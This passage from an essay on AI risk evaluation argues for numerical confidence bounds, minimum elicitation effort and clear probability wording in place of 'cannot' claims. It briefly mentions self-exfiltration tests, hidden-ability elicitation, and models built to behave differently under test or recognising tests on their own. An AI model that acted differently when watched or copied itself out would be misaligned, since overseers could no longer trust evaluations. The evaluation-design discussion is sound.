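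A developer could meet this standard with 59 failed attempts, which would cost about $59,000. The rewritten law is narrower than the original because it permits a model that succeeds only with $100,000 of computing. Legislators who object to that can set a higher budget, but the law has to specify one.

A company framework might say, "We will deploy a model only after ruling out dangerous biological capabilities." The company could write instead:

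> We will treat a model as below the biological threshold only if the upper 95% confidence limit on its score in our laboratory troubleshooting test is below the average score of science undergraduates. Before the test, we will spend at least 200 hours on elicitation, using methods that recovered the hidden ability in all 20 of our control models. If a model does not meet this standard, we will apply the safeguards for the next level.

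The last sentence commits the company to a response when the evidence is inconclusive. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text includes a similar rule for a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence against expert ability, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence of that ability and leads to further testing.

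A model report might say, "We found no evidence that the model can copy itself to another computer." A reader cannot tell whether the developer tried once or a thousand times. A fuller version would be:

> The model failed in all 50 attempts to copy itself to a second server, each with 10 million tokens and standard command-line tools. Under these conditions, its success rate is below 5.8% (95% confidence). We did not test larger budgets or fine-tuned versions.

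### Setting a threshold in a rule

A rule can replace "cannot" with a threshold rate, a confidence level and a minimum elicitation effort. For accidents in ordinary use, the threshold should depend on how many events society will tolerate in total, because a flat limit per use would permit far more events from a widely used product than from a little-used one. If regulators would accept one event a year from a product used 100,000 times a year, the limit is 1 in 100,000, and a developer needs about 300,000 trials without an event to show with 95% confidence that the product meets it. For deliberate misuse, the threshold should depend on how many attempts the expected attacker could make.

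The confidence level is also a policy choice. To show that a rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 clean trials at 95% confidence but 69 at 50%. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* recommends that climate reports routinely use the category "more likely than not", because it matches the wording courts use. A legislator who wants to apply that standard to AI cannot do so just by setting the confidence level at 50%, because a bound at 50% confidence does not make the claim more likely than not to be true. A regulator who wants a probability also has to specify a prior.

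If a rule sets no minimum elicitation effort, the easiest way to comply is to test badly. The rule can specify the computing budget per attempt, the tools, whether testers must try fine-tuning, and the share of control models in which the method must find the ability. It should also require developers to report every test they start, and let them choose in advance a larger test that they can pass even if the system performs the action a few times.

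Some of these numbers will soon be out of date. Aviation regulators put the figure for "extremely improbable" in guidance rather than in the rule, and an AI regulator could put budgets and tools in guidance too, revising them every few months. For harms too rare to test, the rule should specify what other evidence a developer may use, such as proof that a barrier works.

### How readers understand words for probability

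In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls telling a State Department official that this meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what probability they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

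Kent later drew up a table of five grades. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and the lowest grade, "almost certainly not", meant about 7%, give or take 5. A 7% rate would be disastrous for the file agent, so such vocabularies are poorly suited to rare events. The scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) goes lower, but its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, including both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion.

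Readers also tend to interpret extreme probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, which found this tendency for the IPCC's terms in every sample. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but most respondents took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. The same tendency would make readers overestimate the danger of rare harms. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people on average took "rare" to mean a 10% risk. If a model report uses "rare" for an event that happens in 1 run in 10,000, readers who take it to mean 10% will overestimate the rate a thousandfold.

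Experts have this problem too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less.

Adding numbers to the wording helps if readers see them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the reports' authors meant.

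| How the numbers appeared | Average overlap with the intended range |
|---|---|
| No numbers | 32% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% |
| On hovering over the term | 40% |
| In brackets beside the term | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link to the table opened it. A company that defines "negligible" in an appendix should expect similarly few readers to look up the definition, so the number belongs in the same sentence as the word, as in "rare (fewer than 1 run in 1,000, at 95% confidence)".

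These experiments did not include the word "cannot", so the nearest evidence concerns "will", which is just as categorical. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* reports that people who read that an outcome "will" happen did not necessarily reason as though it were certain. Some readers may therefore take "cannot" as a figure of speech rather than literally, and the writer has no way to know which ones.

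### Objections to numerical wording

A zero-failure bound is less prone to false precision than a number based on judgement, because it is calculated from a count and is a limit rather than an estimate. Rounding 1.48% up to 1.5% removes most of the false precision that remains. One of Kent's colleagues complained that fixed definitions gave language a "bogus precision", and Budescu reports that most people avoid exact figures for much the same reason. That objection is partly valid for numbers based on judgement, and Kent cut the first table from 11 grades to five because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The objection is stronger against a single figure for a model's overall risk, which Goemans and colleagues also advise against.

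People can also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures beside its verbal estimates from 2004 to 2011. Analysts resisted at first, because readers might take the figures for scientific measurements, but they later got used to the practice. The head of the trial reported that it drew more attention to their judgements.

Developers could game a published threshold by choosing easy tasks, training the model on the test, or designing it to behave differently under test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. They recommend that developers register in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would change their conclusions. Kaur adds that independent bodies should keep some test prompts secret. These measures do not solve the problem of a model that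 recognises tests on its own. Vague wording does not prevent gaming either, since a developer who has promised only "acceptable" risk can decide what that means after seeing the results.

The most serious objection to stating a numerical bound is that it can hide weak assumptions. In the worked example, the bound could be 0.10% or 1.5% depending on how the developer counted, and "0.10% at 95% confidence" looks more scientific than "we saw no removals". It helps to publish the bound under several assumptions, leading with the version that assumes least. But some assumptions can't be quantified, such as how far next year's requests will differ from this year's. Journalists and customers will often quote the figure without the caveat, so the most important assumption should be in the same sentence as the bound, as in "below 1.5% of runs on tasks like those tested".

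Full disclosure could also help attackers. The risk comes mostly from details such as prompts that worked or laboratory questions with their answers, and much less from counts and confidence levels. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out sensitive parts of a sample question. Developers can also leave dangerous details out of the public report if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. For example, a developer whose search missed 3 of 20 control models should publish that number, but could tell only the institute which kinds of behaviour the search missed.
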